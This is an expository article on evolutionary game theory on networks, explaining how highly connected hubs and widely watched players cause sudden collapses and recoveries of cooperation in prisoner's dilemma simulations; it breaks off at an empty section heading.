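# How highly connected players cause sudden changes in cooperation on networks

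## Games on networks and what counts as a jump

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through a population when individuals copy whoever does well, or when the successful leave more offspring. One branch puts the players on a network, where each plays a simple game with its neighbours, sees how they scored, and either keeps its strategy or adopts one of theirs. Researchers usually want to know how much cooperation survives. They have also noticed that the amount can change suddenly, and that a single player with unusually many connections can cause the change.

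*Dynamic instabilities induced by asymmetric influence* (Kim, Trusina and colleagues, 2002) simulates a grid of about a thousand players, in which about a fifth of the others watch one particular player. For long stretches little changes, and roughly three quarters of the players cooperate. Then the widely watched player defects and happens to earn a very high score. Its watchers copy it, their neighbours copy them, and cooperation collapses almost at once before recovering more slowly. This happened repeatedly in the simulations. Without that player's extra watchers, the same grid showed only small fluctuations.

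### Three games

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by g, while defecting changes neither payoff. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors as long as g is larger than c.

The snowdrift game is milder. Two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. If either shovels, both get home, and if both shovel, they share the work. If one refuses to shovel, the other still does better by shovelling alone than by staying in the car.

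Most network simulations use the weak prisoner's dilemma, a simplified version of the prisoner's dilemma. Its only adjustable number is the temptation b, what a defector earns against a cooperator when mutual cooperation earns 1.

| A player's payoff when... | Prisoner's dilemma | Weak prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | g − c | 1 | g − c/2 |
| it defects, the other cooperates | g | b (above 1) | g |
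| it cooperates, the other defects | −c | 0 | g − c |
| both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift columns follow *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005), with g in place of their b. In the weak game, a player facing a defector gets nothing whether they cooperate or defect, so defecting is no longer strictly better in that case. This makes little difference on a lattice, where the weak game behaves much like a full prisoner's dilemma in which the lone cooperator's loss is small, according to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth).

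Now suppose there is no network, and everyone meets everyone else at random. Write x for the cooperator density, the fraction of players who are cooperating, and U(C) and U(D) for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The replicator equation, the standard model of a well-mixed population, makes a strategy grow in proportion to its advantage:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[U(C) − U(D)]

Cooperation grows when the bracket is positive and shrinks when it is negative. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator earns gx − c on average and a defector earns gx, so the bracket is −c at every value of x and cooperation dies out from any mixed starting point. In the weak version, the bracket is −(b − 1)x, which is also negative, but the decline slows as cooperators become rare.

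In snowdrift the bracket is (g − c) − x(g − c/2). It is positive when cooperators are scarce and negative when they are common, so the population settles where the bracket equals zero, at x = 1 − c/(2g − c). With g = 3 and c = 1, that means 80% cooperators. The average payoff there is 2.4, compared with 2.5 if everyone cooperated, so a slight dilemma remains.

The population reaches both outcomes smoothly. In a well-mixed population of 1,000, one player who switches strategy changes x by a thousandth, and x continues to evolve from almost the same value, so no single player can cause a jump.

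### Networks, and how unequal they are

A player's degree is the number of neighbours it has. On a lattice every player has the same degree, which is eight if the neighbours are the squares a chess king could reach in one move. A random network links pairs of players by chance, and their degrees cluster around the average.

Small-world networks lie between regular and random networks. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz build them by placing players on a ring, linking each to its nearest few neighbours, and then moving one end of some of the links to random players. Szabó and Fáth note that moving little more than 1% of the links is enough to make the typical path between two players short, while a player's neighbours still tend to be linked to each other. *Social dilemmas, network reciprocity and the small-world property* (2024) uses this method with rewiring probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 1 to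 produce regular, small-world and random networks respectively.

None of these networks has hubs, meaning players with degrees far above the average. Even after rewiring, degrees stay close together, as in the small-world network of 1,000 players with average degree 10 in *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (2026).

Hubs appear in scale-free networks, where the share of players with degree k falls off as a power of k. The usual way to build one is the Barabási–Albert procedure, which adds players one at a time and gives each newcomer m links. The chance that a link goes to a particular existing player is that player's degree divided by the sum of all degrees, so players with more links tend to gain new ones faster. Each link has two ends, so the average degree is 2m. In a large network, the share of players with exactly k neighbours is about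 2m²/k³, and the share with k or more is about m²/k².

*Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks* (Holme, Trusina and colleagues, 2003) uses networks of this kind with m = 3 and 20,000 players, which gives an average degree of 6. The formula predicts that about 50 players have 60 or more neighbours and that the biggest hub has around 400. In a random network of the same size and average degree, the best-connected player would have about 18.

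### One round of play

In each round, every player first plays the game with each of its neighbours, making the same move against all of them, and collects its payoffs. Players then revise their strategies.

Under the imitate-the-best rule, a player looks at itself and all its neighbours and takes the strategy of whoever scored highest. Chance plays no part. The Fermi rule is softer. A player picks one neighbour at random and copies it with probability

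1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K])

where K measures noise. When K is small, a player almost always copies a neighbour who did better and almost never one who did worse. When K is large, the choice is close to a coin flip.

"Payoff" has two meanings in these models, and the choice between them can change which player scores higher. Some models use the summed payoff, a player's total from all its games, while others use the averaged payoff, which is that total divided by the player's degree. Suppose b = 1.5 and a defecting hub has 20 neighbours, 8 of whom cooperate. The hub's total is 12 and its average is 0.6. One of those 8 cooperators has four neighbours: the hub and three other cooperators, each scoring less than it does. Its total is 3 and its average is 0.75.

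With summed payoffs and the imitate-the-best rule, the small player sees 12 against its own 3 and defects next round. With averaged payoffs it sees 0.6 against 0.75 and goes on cooperating. The Fermi rule gives the same contrast in softer form. At K = 0.1, if the small player happens to pick the hub, it copies it almost certainly in the summed case and about 18% of the time in the averaged one. (With summed payoffs the hub would outscore it even by cooperating, 8 to 4.)

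Two studies can get different results from what looks like the same game on the same network. Szabó and Fáth describe a case in which scale-free networks greatly increased cooperation in models that summed each player's payoffs, but most of that increase disappeared when another group divided the payoffs by the player's degree.

The timing of updates also affects cooperation. With synchronous updating, all players revise at the same moment, using the same set of scores. Players can instead revise one at a time in random order, which is probably closer to most real social situations. On an eight-neighbour lattice, Szabó and Fáth show that one-at-a-time copying with a little noise wipes out cooperators at a lower temptation than synchronous copying does. Kim and colleagues mention in a note that their collapses still occur when updating is not synchronous, but are rarer and less dramatic. They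 did not measure by how much, which matters because synchronous updating could exaggerate a collapse by making everyone who sees a lucky score react to it at once.

Finally, players can mutate, which means they change strategy at random rather than by copying. Imitation alone cannot bring back a strategy that nobody plays, so without mutation a population that reached full defection would stay there forever. Mutation also breaks cycles that would otherwise repeat endlessly in a simulation. In Kim and colleagues' model, a mutating player draws a strategy at random, so half of the draws change nothing. In Holme and colleagues' model, it plays the opposite of the strategy it would have played. Both groups typically set the rate at 0.001 per player per round, which gives about one draw per round on the thousand-player grid and about twenty reversals per round in a network of 20,000.

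### The quiet lattice

We can call a change in cooperation a jump only if we know how much cooperation ordinarily varies. The reference case is the spatial game that Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992, which puts the weak prisoner's dilemma on a lattice with summed payoffs, synchronous updating, the imitate-the-best rule and no mutation. Nowak (2006) works through the eight-neighbour version in *Spatial Games*, and his arithmetic shows why one defector does so little damage.

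At b = 1.3, the temptation in Kim and colleagues' main runs, a single defector among cooperators earns 8 × 1.3 = 10.4. Its neighbours earn 7 each and the players beyond them earn 8, so all eight neighbours copy the defector, forming a 3 × 3 block of defectors. Defectors earn nothing from each other, so the one in the centre now earns 0, those in the middle of each side earn 3.9, and those at the corners earn 6.5. Each corner defector touches a cooperator who earns 7, so it switches back. That leaves a cross of five defectors, which shrinks to a single defector one round later. The cycle then repeats, so the defectors never occupy more than nine squares.

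The block doesn't change when b is between 7/5 and 8/5, and starts to grow above 8/5. Between 8/5 and 5/3, clusters of cooperators and clusters of defectors can both expand. They constantly collide and break up, but from most starting positions the cooperator density on a large lattice settles very close to 30%. A single defector can transform a fully cooperative lattice in this range, but not suddenly, because a strategy travels at most one square per round. On a 100 × 100 grid with wrapped edges, it needs at least fifty rounds to reach the far side.

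Holme and colleagues likewise describe the dynamics on regular networks as random fluctuations plus quick oscillations, mostly between two alternating patterns. Slightly uneven neighbourhoods are not enough to produce jumps. Nowak also describes players scattered at random over a plane, each playing with everyone within a fixed distance, so that some have more neighbours than others. The dynamics there were, if anything, more static than on the square lattice.

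### Names for jumps

A jump is any sudden large change in cooperator density. It is a drop if the density falls and a surge if it rises. A jump that soon reverses is a spike, and one that leads to a lasting new level is a step. The collapse on Kim and colleagues' grid is both a drop and a downward spike, because cooperation comes back.

The levels between steps are quasi-stable, meaning that the cooperator density stays near one value for a long time until a rare event, such as a mutation in the right player, changes it. A cascade is a chain of imitation that starts at one player and reaches a large part of the network. The term describes how a jump unfolds, while the other terms describe the jump's shape on a plot.

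Researchers have no agreed minimum size for a jump. Kim et al. and Holme et al. both rely mainly on plots of cooperator density over time, where the jumps are easy to see. Holme et al. add a firmer test for quasi-stable levels by counting how often each density occurred over 100 million rounds. They found separate peaks, which would not be expected if density only fluctuated around a single level.

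Kim and colleagues call their pattern "punctuated equilibrium type behavior". The phrase comes from the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, who proposed that species stay much the same for long periods, separated by short bursts of speciation and extinction. The analogy is loose because those bursts leave a different set of species, while cooperation on Kim and colleagues' grid returns to its earlier level after a collapse and the players have the same two strategies as before. Steps between quasi-stable levels fit the phrase better, although nothing new evolves there either.

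### Earning more and having more watchers

A hub can change how a population behaves for two reasons. First, when payoffs are summed, a player with 100 neighbours collects from 100 games and can earn far more than a player with four. Second, more players compare themselves with the hub. Suppose each of the hub's 100 neighbours has four neighbours, including the hub, and follows the Fermi rule. Each picks the hub one time in four, so if everyone revises once per round, an average of 25 players compare themselves with the hub each round. A player with four such neighbours averages one comparison per round.

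In most models, degree controls both how many games a player plays and how many others can copy that player, so it is hard to tell which of the two is responsible for an effect. Averaging the payoffs removes the weight of the extra games without changing how many others can copy the player. A more general approach uses two networks over the same players, one for who plays whom and one for who can copy whom. Szabó and Fáth describe this approach but set it aside for the rest of their review.

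The influential player on Kim and colleagues' grid has about 200 one-way links to players elsewhere on the grid, who count it as a neighbour while it does not count them. These links do not raise the maximum it can earn. Kim and colleagues average payoffs, and the player's score comes only from its own local neighbours, so it can earn at most b, the same as any other defector. By contrast, Eguíluz, San Miguel and colleagues (2005), in *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks*, require a leader to have both a large payoff and a considerable fraction of the population imitating it. In their simulations, such leaders sustain a highly cooperative society, and disturbing one can set off a cascade through the network.

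## The two-hub model and why defecting hubs weaken

A hub that defects among cooperators earns more than anyone around it, so its neighbours copy it. But defectors earn nothing from each other, so the hub's payoff falls with each neighbour that copies it. A cooperating hub gains when neighbours copy it, because they start to cooperate with it. The smallest network that shows the consequences of these effects has two hubs.

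### Two hubs, round by round

The model has two linked hubs, one cooperating and one defecting. Each hub has 50 other neighbours, called leaves, of which 25 cooperate and 25 defect at the start. To keep the sums short, the leaves have no neighbour except their hub. All players play the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5 and summed payoffs. Szabó and Fáth describe a nearly identical model with 49 leaves per hub, taken from work by Francisco Santos, Jorge Pacheco and colleagues.

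Most of the studies in this section use proportional imitation. Each player picks one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour scored higher, copies it with probability

(neighbour's payoff − own payoff) / (b × the larger of the two degrees)

Each hub has 51 neighbours, so the divisor is 1.5 × 51 = 76.5 whenever one of the two players is a hub.

At the start, the cooperating hub earns 25, one from each cooperating leaf. The defecting hub earns 1.5 from each of its 25 cooperating leaves and 1.5 from the other hub, which makes 39. Its cooperating leaves earn 0, so each of them copies it with probability 39/76.5, or 51%. Meanwhile the cooperating hub's defecting leaves earn 1.5 each, and copy their hub with probability (25 − 1.5)/76.5, or 31%. Repeating the calculation gives these averages, as long as neither hub switches:

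| Rounds of copying | Cooperating hub: cooperating leaves | Cooperating hub: payoff | Defecting hub: cooperating leaves | Defecting hub: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 39 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 49 | 49 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 3 | 6 |

The defecting hub loses its lead after a single round. In that round, the cooperating hub has only about a 0.4% chance of copying it, because the cooperating hub picks the other hub one time in 51 and then copies it with probability (39 − 25)/76.5. Leaves compare themselves only with their hub, so they react at once, whereas the hubs rarely compare themselves with each other. By the time they do, the defecting hub is usually the poorer one. In *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007) give the same reason for the order of events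 in full-sized networks.

From about the fifth round on, the defecting hub has a 1.0% to 1.2% chance per round of copying the cooperating hub, so the switch typically takes 80 to 100 rounds.

Its leaves don't follow immediately. Suppose all 50 are defecting when the hub switches. The hub now earns 1, from the other hub, while each leaf earns 1.5 from it, so no leaf has a reason to copy it. One leaf must first return to cooperation for some other reason. The hub then earns 2 and other leaves begin to copy it, each raising the hub's payoff further. Starting from one cooperating leaf, the average number of cooperating leaves reaches about 46 in a dozen rounds. Until the first leaf switches, the hub has only about a 0.6% chance per round of copying a leaf and going back to defecting.

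### What the switch depends on

According to Szabó and Fáth, both hubs need many neighbours, and disturbance from the rest of the network must not be too strong. The hubs' degrees can differ slightly. Their simulation uses the Fermi rule and averages 1,000 runs. To represent the rest of the network, the leaves also copy one another's strategies with probability 0.1.

The arithmetic shows why disturbance matters. If k₁ of the cooperating hub's leaves cooperate, and k₂ of the defecting hub's, the cooperating hub is ahead when

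k₁ > b(k₂ + 1)

With b = 1.5 and k₁ = 50, the defecting hub stays ahead as long as at least 33 of its leaves cooperate. Strong disturbance would keep a similar mix of cooperators and defectors among the leaves of both hubs, so k₁ and k₂ would stay about equal and the cooperating hub would never overtake the defecting one. A little disturbance helps the cooperating hub, though, because it makes the first leaf return to cooperation.

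The copying rule matters just as much. Under the imitate-the-best rule, the cooperating hub would defect immediately, because the defecting hub earns 39 to its 25 in the first round, the only round in which the defecting hub is ahead. Szabó and Fáth also doubt that the mechanism would work under a best-response rule, where players don't copy anyone but choose the move with the highest payoff against their neighbours. How often hubs revise their strategies also matters. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (2024) finds that infrequent revision gives hubs more time to build up a cooperating neighbourhood.

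Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, study the full prisoner's dilemma, with its cost c and benefit g in every game. Let k₁ and k₂ now count all the cooperators around each hub, including the other hub. A cooperating hub with z neighbours earns gk₁ − cz, and a defecting hub earns gk₂, so the cooperating hub is ahead when

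k₁ − k₂ > zc/g

When the cost of cooperating is one fifth of the benefit, a cooperating hub with 51 neighbours needs at least 11 more cooperating neighbours than a defecting hub to earn more than it. The same condition applies against a defecting leaf, but a leaf has only a few neighbours, so the cooperating hub converts leaves to cooperation first and the rival hub later.

The required lead grows with the hub's degree, so Pacheco and colleagues also tried a version in which each cooperator splits a fixed total among its games, and a hub spends no more than any other cooperator. In simulations with 1,000 players, cooperation on scale-free networks could hardly survive an average degree above 10 when cooperators spent a separate amount on each game. With the fixed total, it survived up to an average degree of about 40.

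### From two hubs to whole networks

Santos and Pacheco showed in 2005 that cooperation does unusually well on scale-free networks. They ran the weak prisoner's dilemma on Barabási–Albert networks with an average degree of 4, and cooperators remained common at every temptation up to 2. By comparison, Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators on a four-neighbour lattice with the Fermi rule survive only up to a temptation of about 1.1.

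A year later, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, tested a much wider set of games. Each player received 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector received T, which ranged from 0 to 2, and the cooperator received S, from −1 to 1. These ranges cover the prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift and the stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other's choice.

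The networks had 10,000 players and an average degree of 4, and half the players, chosen at random, cooperated at the start. Players summed their payoffs and used proportional imitation. After 10,000 generations, Santos and colleagues averaged the cooperator density over the next 1,000 generations. They ran each setting 100 times, with ten runs on each of ten networks.

When players add up their payoffs from all their neighbours, a cooperator with many neighbours can earn more than a defector with few. A cooperator with N₁ neighbours, N_D of them defecting, earns N₁ − (1 − S)N_D. A defector with N₂ neighbours, N_D of them also defecting, earns (N₂ − N_D)T. If both have the same number of neighbours, the defector earns more in any prisoner's dilemma. But if T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and each has two defecting neighbours, a cooperator with 20 neighbours earns 17, while a defector with 4 earns 3.

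Santos and colleagues compared four networks. In a complete network, where everyone plays everyone, cooperators died out in the prisoner's dilemma, as theory predicts. Some survived in a random network with modest differences in degree. The other two networks had the same scale-free degrees and differed only in their wiring. One was an ordinary Barabási–Albert network. They made the other by repeatedly swapping the ends of pairs of links, which kept every player's degree the same but removed any tendency for particular players to link to each other.

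On the randomised network, cooperators dominated in snowdrift at every T above 1, and they coexisted with defectors over a larger part of the prisoner's dilemma range. A negative S remained a serious threat to cooperators. On the ordinary Barabási–Albert network, defectors disappeared from the whole snowdrift range, and cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma survived heavier losses to defectors. The oldest players in such a network have the most links and tend to link to each other. Santos and colleagues think this lets cooperating hubs form the compact clusters that random long-range links otherwise break up.

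The result did not depend on all players updating at once, and it held for populations of up to 100,000. But it concerns long-run averages, which could hide a lot of change in individual players' behavior.

### Permanent and fluctuating cooperators

In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues (2007) studied that movement directly. They ran the weak prisoner's dilemma with summed payoffs and proportional imitation on networks of 4,000 players, again with an average degree of 4. After at least 5,000 generations, they followed every player for another 10,000 and sorted the players into permanent cooperators, permanent defectors and those who switched back and forth. They repeated this for at least a thousand networks and starting conditions.

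Over a wide range of temptations, the fluctuating players were the largest group. The cooperator density can therefore stay steady while players keep switching strategies, as long as about as many switch to cooperation as to defection.

On Barabási–Albert networks, the permanent cooperators always formed one connected core that included the hubs, while the permanent defectors sat in several separate clusters. Fluctuating players always lay between the two groups. On random networks without hubs, the permanent cooperators split into several cores over much of the range of temptation to defect, which exposed more of them to fluctuating neighbours. As the temptation rose, permanent cooperation fell abruptly on these random networks but declined smoothly on the Barabási–Albert networks.

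A core is stable if no member earns less than a defecting neighbour. A member with k cooperating neighbours meets this condition if none of its defecting neighbours has more than k/b cooperating neighbours. If b = 1.5, as before, a hub with 40 cooperating neighbours is safe unless a defector next to it has at least 27, while a small player with four is at risk from a defector with only three. As temptation rises, the core therefore loses its outer members first, and the hubs keep cooperating until there are no permanent cooperators left.

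This also means that imitation alone will not normally make a hub in the core defect. If one does defect, something other than copying must have caused it, and in most models that is a mutation.

### Summed or averaged payoffs

The best-known objection to these results is that they depend on adding up each player's payoffs. Wu, Xu and Wang (2005), in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, averaged them instead. They tried imitate-the-best, a form of proportional imitation and the Fermi rule on Barabási–Albert networks of 10,000 players. Cooperation was low over much of the temptation range under all three rules, and under the Fermi rule it vanished above a threshold.

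In their most informative comparison, Wu and colleagues kept proportional imitation and changed only the payoff. With summed payoffs, cooperators were the majority over the whole range of b, as Santos and Pacheco had reported. With averaged payoffs, cooperators became very rare above b = 1.4, and the results were much the same on the scale-free network as on a random network in which every player had four neighbours. Wu and colleagues conclude that the rules of the game matter more than the shape of the network, but this comparison points to averaging as the cause of the drop in cooperation.

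In the two-hub example, averaging payoffs immediately removes the cooperating hub's protection. The hub earns 25 points from 51 games, an average of 0.49, while each of its 25 defecting leaves averages 1.5 from a single game. Under Wu and colleagues' version of proportional imitation, the hub therefore has about a 33% chance of turning to defection in the first round, compared with 0.4% when payoffs are summed.

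Szolnoki and colleagues studied what happens between the two extremes. They gave each player the score

αP + (1 − α)P/k

where P is its summed payoff and k its degree, so that α = 1 means summing and α = 0 means averaging. The cooperator density fell steadily as α decreased. At α = 0, cooperators practically disappeared above b = 1.2, much as they do on a regular network.

Even so, at b = 1.5 the hubs mostly cooperated until α was almost 0. A small weight on the total is enough to favour them. At α = 0.1, our cooperating hub's 25 points count as 2.9, which is still more than a defecting leaf's 1.5. But at low α the hubs changed strategy far more often, and Szolnoki and colleagues argue that they no longer cooperated long enough at a stretch to spread cooperation. Strategies spread from players with more neighbours to players with fewer at every α they examined except 0, where the direction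 reversed.

Whether to sum or average payoffs depends on the population. Summing makes sense if success depends on total resources, as when animals with more food leave more offspring. Averaging makes more sense if people judge a strategy by what it earns per encounter. Maintaining links can also reduce a hub's total payoff. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2023) reports that cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks falls abruptly when the payoff lost to maintaining links reaches a critical value.

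### When links between hubs help

The link between the hubs is central to the two-hub model because the defecting hub can copy a richer cooperator only if the two are neighbours. Researchers agree that cutting such links lowers cooperation but disagree about how much. Citing work by Santos and Pacheco, Szabó and Fáth write that cooperation "evaporates". *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs* (2009) cites the same work but describes a notable fall to a level still above that of regular networks. The randomised networks studied in 2006 fit the milder description better, since cooperation was weaker there than on ordinary Barabási–Albert networks but stronger than on networks whose nodes have similar degrees.

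Li, Wu and colleagues (2009) examined a network that keeps its hubs far apart in *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*. Players stop receiving new links some time after they join, so the network grows into a long chain. Its degrees follow the same power law as a Barabási–Albert network's, but the shortest path between two players with at least 50 neighbours passes through more than 100 others on average, compared with slightly more than one in the Barabási–Albert network. With an average degree of 8 and b = 2, cooperators died out on the chain-like network but made up about 40% of players on the Barabási–Albert network.

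The two networks differ in other ways, so Li and colleagues also simulated the two-hub model, with and without players between the hubs. When they put ten low-degree players in between, cooperation on the defecting hub's side fell almost to zero and stayed there.

The reason is easiest to see with one go-between linked to both hubs. If the go-between cooperates, it earns 1 from the cooperating hub, and the defecting hub earns 1.5 from it. The defecting hub then has no neighbour that earns more than it does, so it never switches. The go-between can also copy the defecting hub and go back to defecting, after which it may copy the cooperating hub again, and so on.

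Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, found that cooperation also suffers when hubs have too many links to each other. They began with Barabási–Albert networks of 1,024 players and swapped links without changing any player's degree. To measure how strongly hubs link to hubs, they multiplied the degrees at the two ends of each link, added up the products, and divided by the highest total possible for those degrees. Cooperation was highest when this measure was around 0.35 to 0.45. Near the maximum of 1, cooperation was poor and most hubs defected.

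Nath and colleagues explain this with a ten-player network in which a defecting hub is linked directly to a cooperating one. Each hub has five neighbours. If b = 1.01 and everyone except the defecting hub cooperates, the rule gives the cooperating hub a 0.207 probability of copying the defecting hub when it picks that hub for comparison. Its overall chance of copying the defecting hub is then about 4% per round. With 51 neighbours each, that chance would be about 0.06%, because the hubs would pick each other less often and their payoffs would differ by a smaller proportion. The small network therefore fails the many-neighbours condition.

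Their simulations of larger networks are harder to dismiss. A likely reason for the poor result at the top of the scale is that hubs there have mostly other hubs for neighbours. These neighbours have high payoffs and many other players they could copy, so they are slow to copy a defecting hub and continue to cooperate with it, which keeps its payoff high. The two-hub model depends on neighbours with low payoffs who copy quickly. Nath's finding and the 2006 results can both be correct if ordinary Barabási–Albert networks lie near the middle of the scale, where defecting hubs have enough low-degree neighbours for their payoffs to fall and enough links to other hubs to then copy a cooperating one.

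### Clusters that do better than hubs

Barabási–Albert networks have very few closed triangles, whereas in real social networks a person's contacts often know each other. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, studied networks with many triangles. He placed the players on a disc, with hubs near the centre and similar players at similar angles, so that nearby players were likely to be linked. A group that fills one slice of the disc is a metric cluster. Most of its links stay inside the slice, so its members interact with few outsiders.

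In each simulation, half the players cooperated at first. Kleineberg chose them at random, gave preference to hubs, or clustered them in one half of the disc. With the temptation at 1.5 and a cooperator losing 0.5 to a defector, random placement always ended with very little cooperation. Starting with the hubs led to high cooperation if the degrees were unequal enough. If the degrees were less unequal but still scale-free, starting with the hubs failed to sustain cooperation, while the cluster survived. As a rough guide, a cluster needed more than 1,000 players, an average clustering coefficient (the share of a player's pairs of neighbours who are themselves neighbours) above 0.5, and a power-law exponent above 2.5 to survive. Higher exponents mean less unequal degrees.

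Two real networks gave opposite results. In a map of Internet operators with an exponent of 2.1, cooperating hubs sustained cooperation in games where a cluster could not. In a network of scientific co-authors with an exponent of 3.9 and far more triangles, clusters did better. That exponent is outside the range of 2 to 3 that Kleineberg gives for scale-free networks, but clusters also did better in his artificial networks with an exponent of 2.9.

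But clusters and hubs sustain cooperation differently. At those payoffs, a network that started with a cooperating cluster ended up with close to the 50% cooperators it had at the start. When hubs succeeded, they spread cooperation to most of the network, and only that kind of influence could make one player's change of strategy affect thousands of others.

### A hub's defection is fast and often temporary

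If everyone in the two-hub model cooperates and a mutation then makes one hub defect, that hub earns 1.5 from each of its 51 neighbours, or 76.5 in total. Its leaves earn 0, so each copies it with probability 76.5/76.5 = 1. In one round, the cooperator density across the two stars falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The defecting hub's payoff falls from 76.5 to 1.5 because the other hub is now its only cooperating neighbour.

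Leaves with other neighbours would react more slowly. If a leaf has four neighbours and the other three cooperate, it picks the hub a quarter of the time and almost always copies it, so the hub loses about a quarter of its cooperating leaves in the first round. This is still fast compared with the recovery, which can't begin until the hub picks the one neighbour worth copying. With 51 neighbours, this takes about 80 rounds on average. The model therefore predicts a sudden drop in cooperation, a period at the lower level, and then a surge once the hub and some leaf are cooperating again.

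Li and colleagues simulated this case with 50 neighbours per hub and b = 1.5. The cooperator density fell almost to zero on the defecting hub's side and later recovered, while on the other side it stayed close to 100%. Their curves average 1,000 runs. The hub switches at a different moment in each run, so the recovery in a single run would be steeper than in the averaged curves.

The surge also appears in full-sized networks. Szolnoki and colleagues plot a run at b = 1.5 in which one hub kept defecting for around 16,000 time steps, with every player getting on average one chance per step to revise its strategy. When the hub switched to cooperation, the defectors around it followed, and the cooperator density rose rapidly to a new level and stayed there. This step change happened without mutation because the population had started from a random mixture and was still settling.

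A drop in cooperation may last. In the first round after the mutation, the defecting hub earns 76.5 and the cooperating hub earns 50, and the cooperating hub has about a 0.7% chance of copying the defecting one. If it does, both hubs defect, and neither has a high-earning cooperator left to copy.

In a larger network other hubs might still cooperate, and the outcome could depend on how much cooperation is left overall. Pacheco and colleagues calculated whether cooperation tends to grow or shrink at each cooperator density on scale-free networks of 500 players. With a cost in every game, cooperation grew above a threshold density and shrank below it. A drop that stops above the threshold should reverse, and one that goes below it should continue. But their calculation averages over many arrangements of cooperators, and two populations with the same density can develop very differently if the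 hubs cooperate in one and defect in the other.

Recovery in the two-hub model also requires summed payoffs. A hub that has just returned to cooperation among 50 defecting leaves averages 1/51 per game, while its leaves average 1.5. Under Wu and colleagues' averaged version of the copying rule, the hub has about a 97% chance of defecting again in the next round. Kim and colleagues also average payoffs, yet cooperation recovers on their grid, so recovery there must work differently.

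## A lattice with one widely copied node

Kim and colleagues wanted to model people, such as media figures, who influence far more people than influence them. Their example is smoking among adolescents, which depends on role models in the media as well as on the people around them.

The 1,024 players occupy a 32 × 32 grid with wrapped edges, and each has eight neighbours. One player, chosen at random, is the influential node. Every other player has a 20% chance of a one-way link to it, and the roughly 205 players who get one are called watchers here. A watcher plays against the influential node as a ninth neighbour and can copy it, but doesn't directly affect the influential node's score or strategy.

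Some runs also include up to about 100 shortcuts, which are ordinary two-way links between random pairs of players. Players play the weak prisoner's dilemma with averaged payoffs and update synchronously using the imitate-the-best rule. The mutation rate is 0.001.

### The score that starts a breakdown

A defecting influential node with n cooperating neighbours scores nb/8. A cooperator scores at most 1, when all its neighbours cooperate. The influential node therefore outscores every possible cooperator when n is greater than 8/b.

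| Cooperating neighbours | Score at b = 1.3 | Score at b = 1.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 7 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.30 | 1.45 |

At b = 1.3, the temptation in the main runs, a defecting influential node needs seven cooperating neighbours to outscore every cooperator. Every watcher then defects in the next round, apart from the odd mutation. With five or six, the outcome depends on the scores in each watcher's neighbourhood. A watcher next to a cooperator who scores 1 won't copy the influential node, but a watcher in a more mixed area might. At b = 1.45, the other temptation Kim and colleagues examine closely, six cooperating neighbours are enough.

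Between breakdowns at b = 1.3, about 76% of the players cooperate. The defectors probably survive in thin lines. In *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) simulates the same kind of lattice without an influential node or mutation, and finds strips of defectors that never disappear and that thicken as temptation rises. A defector in a straight line has two defecting neighbours and six cooperating ones, so at b = 1.3 it scores 0.98. The cooperators beside the line also have neighbours farther from it who score 1, so they keep cooperating and the line stays as it is. If an influential node in such a line gained one more cooperating neighbour, it would start a breakdown.

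The same comparison explains why the average cooperator density falls in steps as temptation rises. Only the order of the scores matters, and it changes when b passes certain ratios of whole numbers. One step is at b = 8/6, or 4/3, where a defector with six cooperating neighbours begins to outscore every cooperator. The density is nearly constant between 5/4 and 4/3, so the exact choice of b = 1.3 has little effect on it.

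### Two rounds to reach most of the grid

Kim and colleagues map the whole grid during four consecutive rounds of one breakdown. In the first round, the influential node is already defecting and scores 0.81 with five cooperating neighbours. In the second, it scores 1.14 with seven. By the third, its neighbours and its watchers across the grid have copied its defection. In the fourth, players near the watchers defect too.

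If 76% of the 205 watchers were cooperating, about 155 players switch to defection in a single round, which lowers the cooperator density by 15 percentage points. Many of these new defectors then score well. A watcher's score is averaged over nine games, and it earns nothing from the defecting influential node, but a defecting watcher with seven cooperating neighbours on the grid still scores 7 × 1.3/9, or 1.01. If everyone except the watchers and the influential node cooperated, about half of the watchers would score at least that much. About 87% of players are watchers or have one next to them, so defection can reach most of the grid in two rounds. Without the one-way links or shortcuts, it would need 16 rounds to reach the farthest square.

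The drops in cooperation depend on the influential node defecting while nearly all its neighbours cooperate. Szabó and Fáth write that the drops come after this node flips from cooperation to defection. A flip can cause a drop, because if all eight neighbours cooperate, a single mutation gives the influential node a score of 1.3. But a flip isn't necessary. In the breakdown that Kim and colleagues map, the influential node was already defecting and its neighbours changed. They also ran a version in which it always defects, and the model behaved qualitatively the same.

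### Why cooperation returns

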